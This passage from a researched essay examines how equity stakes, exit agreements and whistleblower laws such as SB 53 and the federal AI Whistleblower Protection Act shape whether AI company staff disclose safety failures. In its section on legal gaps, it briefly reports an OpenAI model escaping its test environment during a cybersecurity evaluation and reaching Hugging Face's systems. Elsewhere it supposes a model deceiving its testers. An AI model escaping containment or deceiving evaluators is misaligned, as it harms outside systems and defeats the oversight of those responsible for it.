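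So colleagues at an AI company do not always turn against an employee who speaks out. But Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were warning about the technology and the race to build it. As Nolan notes, Anthropic itself told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so such a warning gave the market little new information. Investors would learn more from a leaked report that a particular product had failed a particular test. Colleagues who applaud the general warning may not welcome such a leak, particularly if it comes out a week before they can sell their shares.

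### Deciding that the failure is minor

The formula describes someone who concludes that a failure is serious and then considers what they would lose by saying so. In practice, the possible loss can influence the conclusion. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept a welcome conclusion on weaker evidence than an unwelcome one. It can easily affect judgments about AI failures, because the evidence can be read in more than one way. If a model deceives its testers, it might be dangerous, or the test might have been badly designed, and capable people at the same company will disagree about which.

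A small shift in judgement can be enough to keep an employee quiet. Suppose the employee in the example would give up $2 million to disclose a serious failure and nothing to disclose a minor one. Speaking up has an expected cost of $1,205,000, so it is worthwhile only if the employee thinks the failure has at least about a 60 per cent chance of being serious. With an unbiased estimate of 70 per cent, the employee speaks up. If a wish to keep the money lowers that estimate to 55 per cent, the employee stays quiet and may later say, sincerely, that the shares played no part in the decision.

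The same wish can influence staff before anyone has to decide whether to disclose a failure. An engineer who half expects a bad result can put off running another test, and a manager can decide that an odd finding needs more study before anyone writes it up. There may then be little written evidence to disclose.

Ho's suspicion that most of his former OpenAI colleagues did not think much about their equity is weaker evidence against the silencing view than it appears, because a bias can affect people who do not think about it. This also makes the view hard to test. An outsider cannot tell an employee who wrongly dismisses a failure because of their shares from one who correctly judges it to be minor.

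The bias can also have sources other than money. An employee with no shares may want to believe the best of the company because the work is prestigious or most of their friends work there. The bias can also work against the company, since a person who has resigned in protest has a strong motive to think the problem was grave. Owning shares in a competitor could have the same effect. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before Anthropic, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so that stake does not seem to have softened his view of OpenAI.

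### Savings in one company, and employees who are already rich

Expected losses understate the problem for people who have nearly all their wealth in one company. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites press estimates that the equity Kokotajlo believed he was giving up was worth about $1.7 million to $2 million. He put it at around 85 per cent of his family's wealth. If the employee in the example has $400,000 outside the company, the equity is about 95 per cent of their wealth. Assuming again that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person, the 30 per cent chance of losing $3 million in unvested equity is as bad as a certain loss of about $1.07 million, somewhat more than the $900,000 expected loss in the table.

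The difference is much larger if one decision by the company can take away all of the employee's equity. With a 30 per cent chance of losing the vested and unvested equity together, the expected loss is $2.1 million, but this employee would give up about $4.3 million to avoid the risk. The employee's salary would also stop on the same day. Ordinary financial advice is to avoid holding savings in the company that pays one's wages, but staff who cannot sell their equity cannot follow it.

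One objection is that many of these employees are already rich. Someone with $44 million, the argument goes, can lose a million without much caring, and so is free to be honest.

But a richer employee stands to lose more than a million dollars, because every term in the formula grows with the stake. Someone with ten times the equity in the example would expect to lose about $12 million, which is still 17 per cent of the holding. If people judge losses in proportion to what they have, owning more company shares does not make it easier to speak up. A stake of $44 million is also not typical, since the median at Anthropic is probably about a quarter of that.

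Some employees also plan to give much of their money away. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to donate 80 per cent of their equity, which Fore says could come to more than $100 billion. Many early staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. For someone who plans to donate a fortune, the fiftieth million may matter nearly as much as the first, because a charity can use either. That person also has a respectable reason to keep quiet, since a lower share price would mean less for good causes.

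The objection is more convincing for people who have already sold enough shares to live on. They could lose the rest without moving house or looking for another job. Many of them are probably early employees, who know the company well and would be believed.

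## The view that owners have reason and means to speak

An employee who expects to hold shares for years can lose more from a hidden failure than from one disclosed today. A security flaw in a new model does little damage while a few customers are testing it. A year later, thousands of businesses may depend on the model, and the company may face lawsuits over both the flaw and its concealment. A long-term owner should therefore want someone to speak up early. Owners may also be better able to speak up themselves, because staff whose shares have made them rich can afford to lose a job.

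An employee with a good reason to expose a failure may be unable to afford a lawyer, and one with plenty of money may not want to expose anything.

### When early disclosure pays

Let d be the fraction by which the shares fall if the failure comes out now. Let r be the chance that a hidden failure surfaces later, and D the larger fall if it does. An employee who will hold the shares throughout gains from early disclosure when

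d < r·D

Suppose the shares would fall 3 per cent if a failure were disclosed now and 12 per cent if it were discovered later, and the chance of later discovery is 40 per cent. Disclosure would cost the employee 3 per cent of the holding, while silence would cost an expected 4.8 per cent, so the employee would do better if the failure came out now. With falls of this size, silence would be the better financial choice only if the chance of later discovery were below 25 per cent.

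If the employee has a 50 per cent chance of selling all the shares before the failure surfaces, the expected later loss drops to 2.4 per cent, and staying silent becomes the better financial choice. In this example, the incentive reverses once the chance of selling exceeds 37.5 per cent.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found a similar temptation among managers whose companies had suffered cyberattacks. Managers with more discretion over whether to report an attack were inclined to trade on the news they withheld. Managers were less likely to trade before reporting an attack where state law clearly required a report. An engineer has less control over disclosure than these managers, since a colleague may reveal the failure before the engineer can sell.

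Insider trading law should remove the temptation, but sales can generally continue under a trading plan that the employee set up before finding the failure. Most ordinary Anthropic staff must use such plans and wait 60 days before the first sale, according to *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Some will probably learn of a failure after scheduling sales.

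An employee who cannot sell their shares cannot escape a later fall in the price, and so may have more reason to disclose a failure than a colleague who expects to sell next month. Critics usually complain that illiquid equity ties staff to the company, but here that tie encourages them to speak. This incentive works best when nobody can sell, as in a strict lock-up. If the company chooses who may join a tender offer, employees who speak may lose the chance to sell, which gives them a reason to stay silent.

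Employee owners may also not think so far ahead. *Public Company Study Says Employee Ownership Hurts Performance*, an article from the American employee-ownership organisation NCEO, describes a study of 100 companies with employee stock ownership plans and 115 with other share plans. The researchers found weaker long-term investment at these companies than at public companies in general. They argued that workers would vote their shares for higher current wages and short-term stock gains. NCEO objected that the researchers had not explained how workers could do this. The objection is fair, but the study is at least a reason not to assume that every employee shareholder is patient.

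### The price of acting alone

The employee in the earlier cost example held $7 million of equity. Under the figures above, early disclosure would save 1.8 per cent of that, or $126,000. But the expected cost of dismissal and exclusion from share sales was $1.1 million, so publicising the failure would still leave the employee about $974,000 worse off.

If the company were worth $1 trillion, its owners would together gain $18 billion from early disclosure, but only the employee who disclosed would be punished. Economists call this the free-rider or 1/N problem. In a group of N equal owners, the one who acts bears all the harm and receives only 1/N of the benefit, so each would prefer that someone else act.

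Raising the failure inside the company makes more financial sense. If managers fix it before outsiders find out, the shares may not fall at all, and the employee avoids the full expected loss of 4.8 per cent, or $336,000. The internal report in the earlier example had an expected cost of $150,000, so it is worth making if the employee sees at least a 45 per cent chance that managers will fix the problem. An employee whose managers ignored the last three reports would probably put the chance lower.

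Ownership also gives no financial reason to expose a failure that mostly hurts other people. Suppose a company skips a safety test to launch a model a month early, and the public suffers any resulting harm, which nobody can trace back to the company. D may then be close to zero, and the early launch may even raise the share price. An employee might still object on moral grounds, but the shares would be a reason to keep quiet.

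### What workers do about a slacking colleague

Many workers do act for the benefit of the group. In *Worker Responses to Shirking Under Shared Capitalism*, Freeman, Kruse and Blasi (2008) asked people what they did when a colleague was not working properly. They used two national American surveys, each with about 1,100 employees of for-profit companies, and their own survey of 41,206 workers at 14 companies with profit sharing, employee share ownership or similar schemes.

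At the companies where the researchers asked about actual behaviour, 59 per cent of workers had seen a colleague slack for an extended period. Of those workers, 46 per cent told a supervisor or manager, 34 per cent talked to the colleague and 29 per cent did nothing. They could give more than one answer.

Workers with more group-based pay were more likely to say they would act. In the national surveys, the link was strongest in the smallest workplaces, where each person gets a larger share of any gain, and among workers who trusted management. It was weaker among people who planned to look for another job within a year. Freeman and colleagues suggest that those workers expected to be gone before the company paid out the profits. This fits the idea that an owner who will exit early has less reason to speak.

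One company introduced a new profit-sharing plan between two rounds of the survey six months apart. The proportion of workers who said they were very likely to confront a slacking colleague rose from 42 to 55 per cent. The proportion who gave possible harm to their bonus or the stock as a reason to act rose from 39 to 56 per cent. The researchers could not match individual workers between the rounds and had no second company for comparison. But little else in the answers changed, so the plan probably had some effect.

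Shares mattered less than profit sharing. The national data showed no link between action and stock ownership or options alone. At the 14 companies, workers who had received options in the previous year were more likely to act, but the size of the grant and of their holdings made no apparent difference. The very large stakes at AI companies may therefore do little more than smaller ones to make staff watch one another. *Beyond Agency Theory*, a five-year study of 156,051 employees of a carmaker, reports a similar pattern for suggestions about better ways to work. Share plans were associated with more suggestions, but equity ownership alone had no meaningful immediate effect.

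For *Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting* (2017), Carpenter, Robbett and Akbar ran a laboratory experiment in which groups of four played a repeated game about office life for real money. Participants who shared in the firm's profits were more willing to give management accurate information about their peers. The researchers argue that a small share of the profits may be too little to make someone work harder but enough to make them report a colleague, especially if they dislike people who don't do their part.

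However, reporting a slacker is much easier than reporting a failure that managers want to hide, because the boss usually wants to hear about the slacker. The most common reason workers gave Freeman and colleagues for not acting, at 45 per cent, was that dealing with slacking was the supervisor's job. Workers can't rely on the supervisor to deal with a hidden test result if the supervisor is the one who hid it.

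Even reporting a slacker can cause trouble. About a third of workers who acted said the colleague resented it, although 45 per cent said other employees appreciated it. Those with more group-based pay were more likely to fear resentment, perhaps because the colleague would think they were acting for the money. An AI company employee with millions of dollars in shares could easily face the same suspicion.

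### Fraud and disclosure at companies with employee shareholders

Research on fraud comes closer to the problem, because managers are often the ones committing it. Chinese companies adopted employee share plans at different times, so Wu, Cao and Zhang (2023), in *Do non-executive employees matter in curbing corporate financial fraud?*, could compare the change in fraud at companies with a new plan with the change over the same period at companies without one. The plans reduced fraud, and the reduction came from the shares held by ordinary staff, not those held by executives. The effect was larger where governance was weak and where the plans were more generous or covered more people.

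American evidence is similar. Kim and Patel (2024), in *Nonlinear Effect of Employee Ownership on Organizational Financial Misdeeds*, studied 388 investment firms from 2000 to 2015 and found that employee ownership was associated with fewer financial misdeeds only at medium to high levels. The association was stronger in smaller firms. Birkhead's *Keeping them honest?* reports that, among larger American companies between 2008 and 2019, managers manipulated earnings less at those with broad employee ownership.

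These results seem to conflict with those of Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, who found that companies with more staff options faced fewer whistleblowing allegations. But they studied companies already accused of false accounting, where any deterrent had presumably failed. Employee owners may discourage managers from starting a fraud but still be reluctant to expose one that has begun.

The reduction in fraud could also mean that staff kept their company's secrets, since researchers can count only the fraud that somebody discovers. Wu and colleagues report that their result held when they checked for this problem. They also attribute the reduction to closer monitoring from inside and outside the company, and inside monitoring can mean that an accountant asks an awkward question without anybody going to the press.

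Companies with employee shareholders sometimes also tell investors more. NCEO's *Corporate Disclosure by Publicly Traded ESOP Companies* describes research by Francesco Bova on 279 public companies. Employee ownership was associated with more and better disclosure at unionised companies but had no measurable effect at the others. In *Employee Ownership and Firm Disclosure*, Bova, Dou and Hope (2015) argue that managers may hide good results from workers who could use them to demand higher pay, and that workers who own shares have less reason to make such demands. If that is right, managers disclose more because they have less to fear in wage talks, and the finding is poor evidence that employee owners expose safety failures.

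Attachment to a company can also make people behave worse. John Bingham, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, told BYU's news service that people may lie to customers, sell unsafe products or shred documents to help their employer. He was describing workers who identify with their organisation, whether or not they own part of it. Still, many AI company staff believe strongly in their employer's mission, and owning shares could strengthen that loyalty.

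### Which wealth makes people independent

Even a modest financial cushion can make people more willing to complain. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties rose too, which suggests that many of the extra complaints had merit. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. An earlier version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law fully protecting whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 per cent.

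Unemployment benefit is tiny compared with an AI researcher's pay, but it is paid in cash after the job ends, and the employer does not decide when. Much of the wealth at AI companies lacks those advantages.

| Kind of wealth | Use to someone who has just resigned | What the company can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and investments elsewhere | Pays for living costs and a lawyer | Usually nothing without going to court |
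| Freely tradable company shares | The same, once sold | Nothing directly, though the news may lower the price |
| Vested shares in a private company | Little until a sale or listing | Exclude the holder from sales and, under some contracts, buy back or cancel the shares |
| Unvested equity | None, because the employee loses it | Take it away by dismissing the employee |

Someone with $600,000 in the bank who spends $150,000 a year can live for four years without a salary, not counting legal fees. A colleague with the same expenses, $5 million in shares that cannot be sold and $30,000 in the bank can last about ten weeks. The second person is much richer but may need a new job, and a reference to get it, almost immediately.

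Axios notes that Google researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. Google's parent company is publicly traded, so they could probably sell that stock. Anthropic did not control Jacob Coxon's OpenAI shares when he resigned.

Scarce skills can also give employees independence, even if they have little savings. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the shortage of top researchers gives them "enormous leverage over their employers", along with favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to speak in public. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must take safety seriously to keep such people. This scarcity is probably the best argument that staff at AI companies are unusually free to speak, but it applies mainly to researchers whom a rival would hire immediately. A product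 tester or a lawyer may be much easier to replace. OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi presents as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent had limits.

Savings can replace a whistleblower's salary, but they cannot easily replace a career or friendships with former colleagues. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, examined the financial, career and social consequences for up to 1,168 people who had sued companies accused of defrauding the American government. Savings also let an unhappy employee resign without speaking out.

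Owners who sell shares to become financially independent have less reason to speak. An employee who has sold everything can afford a lawyer but loses nothing if a hidden failure later ruins the company, while one who has sold nothing would lose money but cannot afford the lawyer. The employee best placed to speak has sold enough to live on and cannot soon sell the rest. An early Anthropic employee who took the full $2 million from the company's first buyback, and whose remaining shares are still under the lock-up, is fairly close to this position.

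## The "Right to Warn" letter and what became of its demands

A third view is that the problem lies in the terms attached to the shares, which a company or a legislature can change. On this view, a large stake need not keep its owner quiet if the employer cannot use equity as a punishment and the law protects anyone who reports a danger. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that Kokotajlo helped organise, is the best-known statement of this view. It came out on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units.

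Thirteen people signed the letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of whom withheld their names, and two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and the lawyer Lawrence Lessig advised the group for free.

Five of the signatories still worked at an AI company, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name. Nanda could presumably sell any vested Google stock freely, whereas the four at OpenAI needed the company's permission to sell equity. Five people are too few to show that this is why the four stayed anonymous.

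### Risks that no law yet covers

The letter says that AI companies have private information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They also had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not think special corporate governance structures would overcome these incentives. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements barred them from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be at fault.

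This argument covers only the companies' financial incentives. The letter does not mention that employees who own shares might also prefer silence, and it assumes that staff would speak if the rules allowed it.

Whistleblower law offered the letter's signatories little help, because most of it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they raised came from conduct that was not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that one federal law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it covers only government employees. Private-sector protections mostly apply to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, require a suspected breach of the law. An engineer at a government laboratory could therefore be protected for a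 warning that would leave an engineer at OpenAI unprotected.

Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

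### What the letter asked companies to promise

The letter asked companies to make four promises. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and would not punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". The promise covers only criticism over risk, so a company could still forbid former employees from calling its products overpriced.

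The signatories also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Callers to a company hotline have to trust the company not to identify them, while a verifiable system would let them check that the company cannot. OpenAI's later use of ChatGPT to trace leaks is a good reason to want such a system. But no system can hide someone who reports a test result that only three people saw.

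Third, companies would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property were appropriately protected. How much staff could disclose would depend largely on who decides what protection is appropriate, because a company can describe almost any unpublished test result as a trade secret.

The boldest demand was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous channel if the company had one. Until it did, staff could still go public. This gives companies a reason to create such a channel, but the letter does not specify who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed.

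The letter asked AI companies for voluntary promises. Employees could rely on them in court only if a company wrote them into a contract or a legislature made them law.

### How far "any vested economic benefit" reaches

The phrase about vested benefits is the only part of the letter that deals with employees' own money. A critic can lose money in four main ways, and the promise covers some much better than others.

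The letter plainly forbids cancelling a critic's vested units. But it would still let a company cancel the units of departing employees who did not sign a release of claims, provided the release did not also forbid criticism, because those employees would be losing their units for keeping the right to sue. A critic who expected to bring a retaliation case would be especially reluctant to sign.

Excluding someone from a tender offer probably breaks the promise too, because "hindering" is broader than "cancelling". A company might reply that the shares have vested but the chance to sell them has not, since nobody has a right to take part in the sale. That reading would make the promise nearly worthless to people with illiquid equity, and the signatories can hardly have intended it. The motive would be harder to prove. It is obvious if a company bars one prominent critic, but a company that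 bars all former employees, critics included, can give a commercial reason.

The word "vested" excludes equity that an employee has yet to earn. A company that dismissed a critic who held $3 million of unvested equity would break its promise to allow open criticism, but not its promise about vested benefits.

Nor does the promise cover a fall in the share price, which is not retaliation, so no change to the wording would help.

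The employee in the earlier cost example had $4 million of vested and $3 million of unvested equity, and publicised a failure that cut the share price by 3 per cent.

| Loss | Expected cost | Does the promise about vested benefits cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, under terms like OpenAI's in 2024 | $2,000,000 | Yes |
| Exclusion from share sales | $200,000 | Probably |
| Unvested equity lost through dismissal | $900,000 | No |
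| Fall in the share price | $105,000 | No |

If the employer kept only this promise, the employee's expected cost of speaking would be $1,005,000, about a third of the $3,205,000 under OpenAI's 2024 terms. But at a company that had already given up cancellation, the promise would lower that cost by only $200,000, from $1,205,000 to $1,005,000.

A company that kept all four promises would not dismiss the employee either, which leaves only the $105,000. So for a failure of this size, better terms and rules would remove nearly all the cost. But if the news cut the share price by 30 per cent, the employee would still expect to lose $1,050,000 of the original $2,150,000, even under the best possible terms. The third view is therefore weakest for the failures that matter most to investors.

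### Replies and objections

OpenAI made no commitments in response to the letter. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME. In support of the letter, Lessig argued that employees are "an important line of safety defense" that would fail if they could not speak without punishment.

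Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist who directs an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, made the sharpest criticism in *The Open Letter*. He had expected a warning about bias, misinformation and loss of control, and was baffled to find a complaint about paperwork. He thought the signatories should speak out, because they were clever people who could write books and would always find something to do. "But what have they got to lose? Everything? Sure," he wrote, but he argued that they would gain more by acting on their beliefs.

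Hammond was right that the letter describes no particular failure. It does name the dangers he lists, but only in its second paragraph and in general terms. His appeal to courage is less persuasive, because a safety system that works only when employees are willing to lose everything will miss most of what they know. Some signatories had also shown courage. Kokotajlo had already refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers when he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth, and seven signatories gave their names.

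A better objection is that some information should stay secret. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had argued that safety researchers need to trust one another to keep confidences. Publication can also do direct harm, since a detailed account of how someone got a model to help with a weapon could teach others to do the same. The letter's safeguards leave the decision to publish to an employee who may be angry, mistaken or unaware of what an attacker would find useful. In *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Gantt treats balancing useful disclosure against trade secrets as one of the main difficulties in writing whistleblower law. Reporting to a regulator avoids much of the problem, because officials can investigate without publishing the details.

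VentureBeat noted that other technology companies used some of the same kinds of agreement. That makes OpenAI's conduct less unusual, but it means a departing employee might face the same terms at the next company.

### What companies have promised since

OpenAI's changes to its exit papers and share sales in May and June 2024 met part of the first demand, although the company still controlled the sales.

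Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules. The version that took effect in October 2024 said Anthropic would not use non-disparagement terms to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. They could also reveal that they had signed such terms, which OpenAI's release had forbidden. Anthropic also promised protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. But the policy did not cover access to share sales, and Anthropic can rewrite it.

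Progress on whistleblowing policies has been slower. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that only one of seven companies, OpenAI, had published its full policy. Publishing a policy lets staff and outsiders check what the company has promised before anyone needs to use it. In July 2026 AIWI was still campaigning for companies to publish theirs, so some presumably had not.

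AIWI fills part of the role the letter proposed for an independent organisation. Through its Third Opinion service, an employee can ask outside experts a question anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The experts can tell the employee whether a worry is reasonable, but they cannot inspect the model or make the company respond.

The demand for open criticism is the hardest to assess. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, but OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October made some people doubt how much criticism the company would accept. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). No company is known to have adopted the boldest demand, a general promise not to punish staff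 who publish confidential information after other channels fail.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive SEC whistleblower rewards. They asked the SEC to investigate and to fine OpenAI for each unlawful agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

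OpenAI's reply did not address the gap that worried the letter's signatories. A "protected disclosure" is normally one the law already protects, so a policy that covers only such disclosures adds little for someone worried about a legal but dangerous product.

The complaint relied on SEC rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. Sayidali and colleagues stress that imposing a silencing agreement can break the rule even if nobody stays silent because of it. OpenAI's defence that it had never cancelled anyone's units would therefore not have answered the complaint.

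OpenAI's exit papers only partly support the complaint. They let former staff help federal agencies but made them give up any money an agency might recover for them. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees waive whistleblower awards. If OpenAI's waiver covered those awards, it had the same flaw.

The SEC does not usually confirm its investigations, and what it did with this complaint is not publicly known. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues noted a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year and one penalty of $18 million, but mentioned no case against OpenAI.

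Even a successful complaint would have had limited value to someone worried about safety. The rule protects communication with the SEC about securities law, and a skipped safety test normally comes under that law only if the company misled investors about it. Such reports have become more relevant at Anthropic since its listing, because it now has public shareholders to inform. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders, now covers its staff too. It would also cover OpenAI's staff if their company listed.

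### California's SB 53 and the federal bill

California and Congress have both tried to protect people who warn about AI itself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover many more people but is still a bill. Gantt compares the two, and *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) examines the federal text in detail.

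| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Californian employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors, at AI companies and elsewhere |
| What they may report | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, and security flaws that could let someone steal a model |
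| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues | Congress, the US attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, and managers or colleagues with power to act |
| Lost equity | No express right to recover it | Probably recoverable if vested, uncertain if unvested |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In committee since May 2025 |

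Whether SB 53 protects a worker depends heavily on their job description. A tester who checks whether a model can help build a weapon should qualify, but a product engineer who comes across the same result may not. Contractors and outside auditors are not covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards to late amendments.

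The danger must also involve a "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must occur in one of a few listed ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Gantt gives the example of an employee who discovers that a chatbot fosters emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes. That would probably not qualify in California, but it would count as a danger to public health under the federal bill.

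An employee can often avoid the catastrophe test by reporting a breach of SB 53 itself. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who finds that the company has abandoned a published commitment could report that as a violation. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report suspected legal violations. By turning voluntary safety promises into legal duties, SB 53 therefore protects more people than its definition of a covered employee suggests.

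SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This is the closest the law has come to the anonymous process the 2024 letter called for. However, the reports go to the company rather than to an independent expert body, and SB 53 does not require that staff be able to verify their anonymity.

California's SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. It probably would not have stopped OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement, because that agreement mainly restricted public criticism, which the act does not protect.

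The federal bill takes its more useful definition of danger from the law for government employees. But an employee would also have to show a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues warn that a company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection. They want Congress to delete that phrase and extend the bill to breaches of state AI law, since as drafted it would not protect someone who reported a violation of SB 53.

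Neither law adequately covers the outsiders who test models. A researcher at an independent evaluation organisation may have no contract with the developer and no shares that could lose value, but the developer can still cut off access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the federal bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

### The bill's progress in Congress

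The controversy over the exit papers helped lead to the federal bill. The Institute for Law & AI says it helped convince employees, commentators and lawmakers that existing law had gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who introduced the bill, said that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discouraged AI staff from approaching the government, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

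The bill has supporters in both parties but has not advanced. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists six cosponsors and no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed almost identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

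That chance soon shrank because the Senate failed, in a vote of 50 to 46, to bring its version of the defence bill to the floor. The House had passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, expected that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the text its committee had written. Any proposal that senators had hoped to add on the floor would then be included only if the negotiators added it. Congress was still considering other additions to the defence bill in early December, The Washington Sun reported. If no bill carrying the protections passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

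Other proposals were no further along. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which includes its own whistleblower protections. In October, Trahan and two colleagues introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at any company that the Federal Trade Commission regulates (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). That month, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a separate AI bill from the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar as a long way from a deal.

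Disagreement about whistleblowers does not seem to be the main obstacle. On *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast about the bill, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI saw no downside to it and said that at most it "doesn't go far enough".

### Reports to the press

SB 53 and the federal bill protect staff who report failures to managers or the government, but not those who go to the press. These protections therefore help most with reports that were already much less risky than going to the press. They could still bring failures to public attention if a regulator investigates and publishes its findings.

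Gitau and colleagues propose protecting people who go public after official channels have failed, when using those channels would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The protection would not cover disclosures of classified information. Their proposal is close to the letter's boldest demand. They acknowledge that it has no precedent in the United States, though some other jurisdictions protect public warnings about imminent risks.

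The federal bill also does little for people before they report. It would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure, but would not penalise the company for imposing the agreement. Sayidali and colleagues would make the attempt to silence people unlawful, as the SEC's rule does. They cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that sweeping agreements deter reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

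### Recovering lost equity

The federal bill would offer reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a jury in federal court after 180 days. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, says an employment contract could not take these rights away or force the dispute into arbitration. OpenAI's 2024 release had required arbitration.

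Employees would have at least six years after the retaliation to file a complaint. This matters for illiquid equity because a company may not get a chance to exclude a critic from a share sale until long after the critic has left.

But "back pay" may not include shares. Suppose a company dismisses an employee who earns $250,000 a year in salary and has $3 million of unvested equity, due to vest evenly over three years. The employee wins in court two years later. Double back pay on the $500,000 of lost salary would be $1 million, about 29 per cent of the $3.5 million the employee has lost in salary and equity. If the court also counted the $2 million of equity that would have vested by then, double back pay would be $5 million.

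Courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost options and other equity, but they have also called such losses speculative. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, a recent case in which the court held that stock options were not "wages". Private company shares are particularly hard to value because their price may change sharply between funding rounds. Anthropic's staff can now point to a daily market price, but they and the company could still disagree about which day's price to use.

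Vested equity should be easier to recover, but the bill's supporters are unsure. In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues thought the bill probably allowed its recovery. A month later, three of the same four researchers wrote that a court might or might not read the bill as covering the cancellation of vested equity. They proposed adding a sentence that would expressly make such cancellation unlawful retaliation. Former employees would find it even harder to challenge exclusion from a tender offer, because the bill bans discrimination in the terms and conditions of employment and they are no longer employed by the company.

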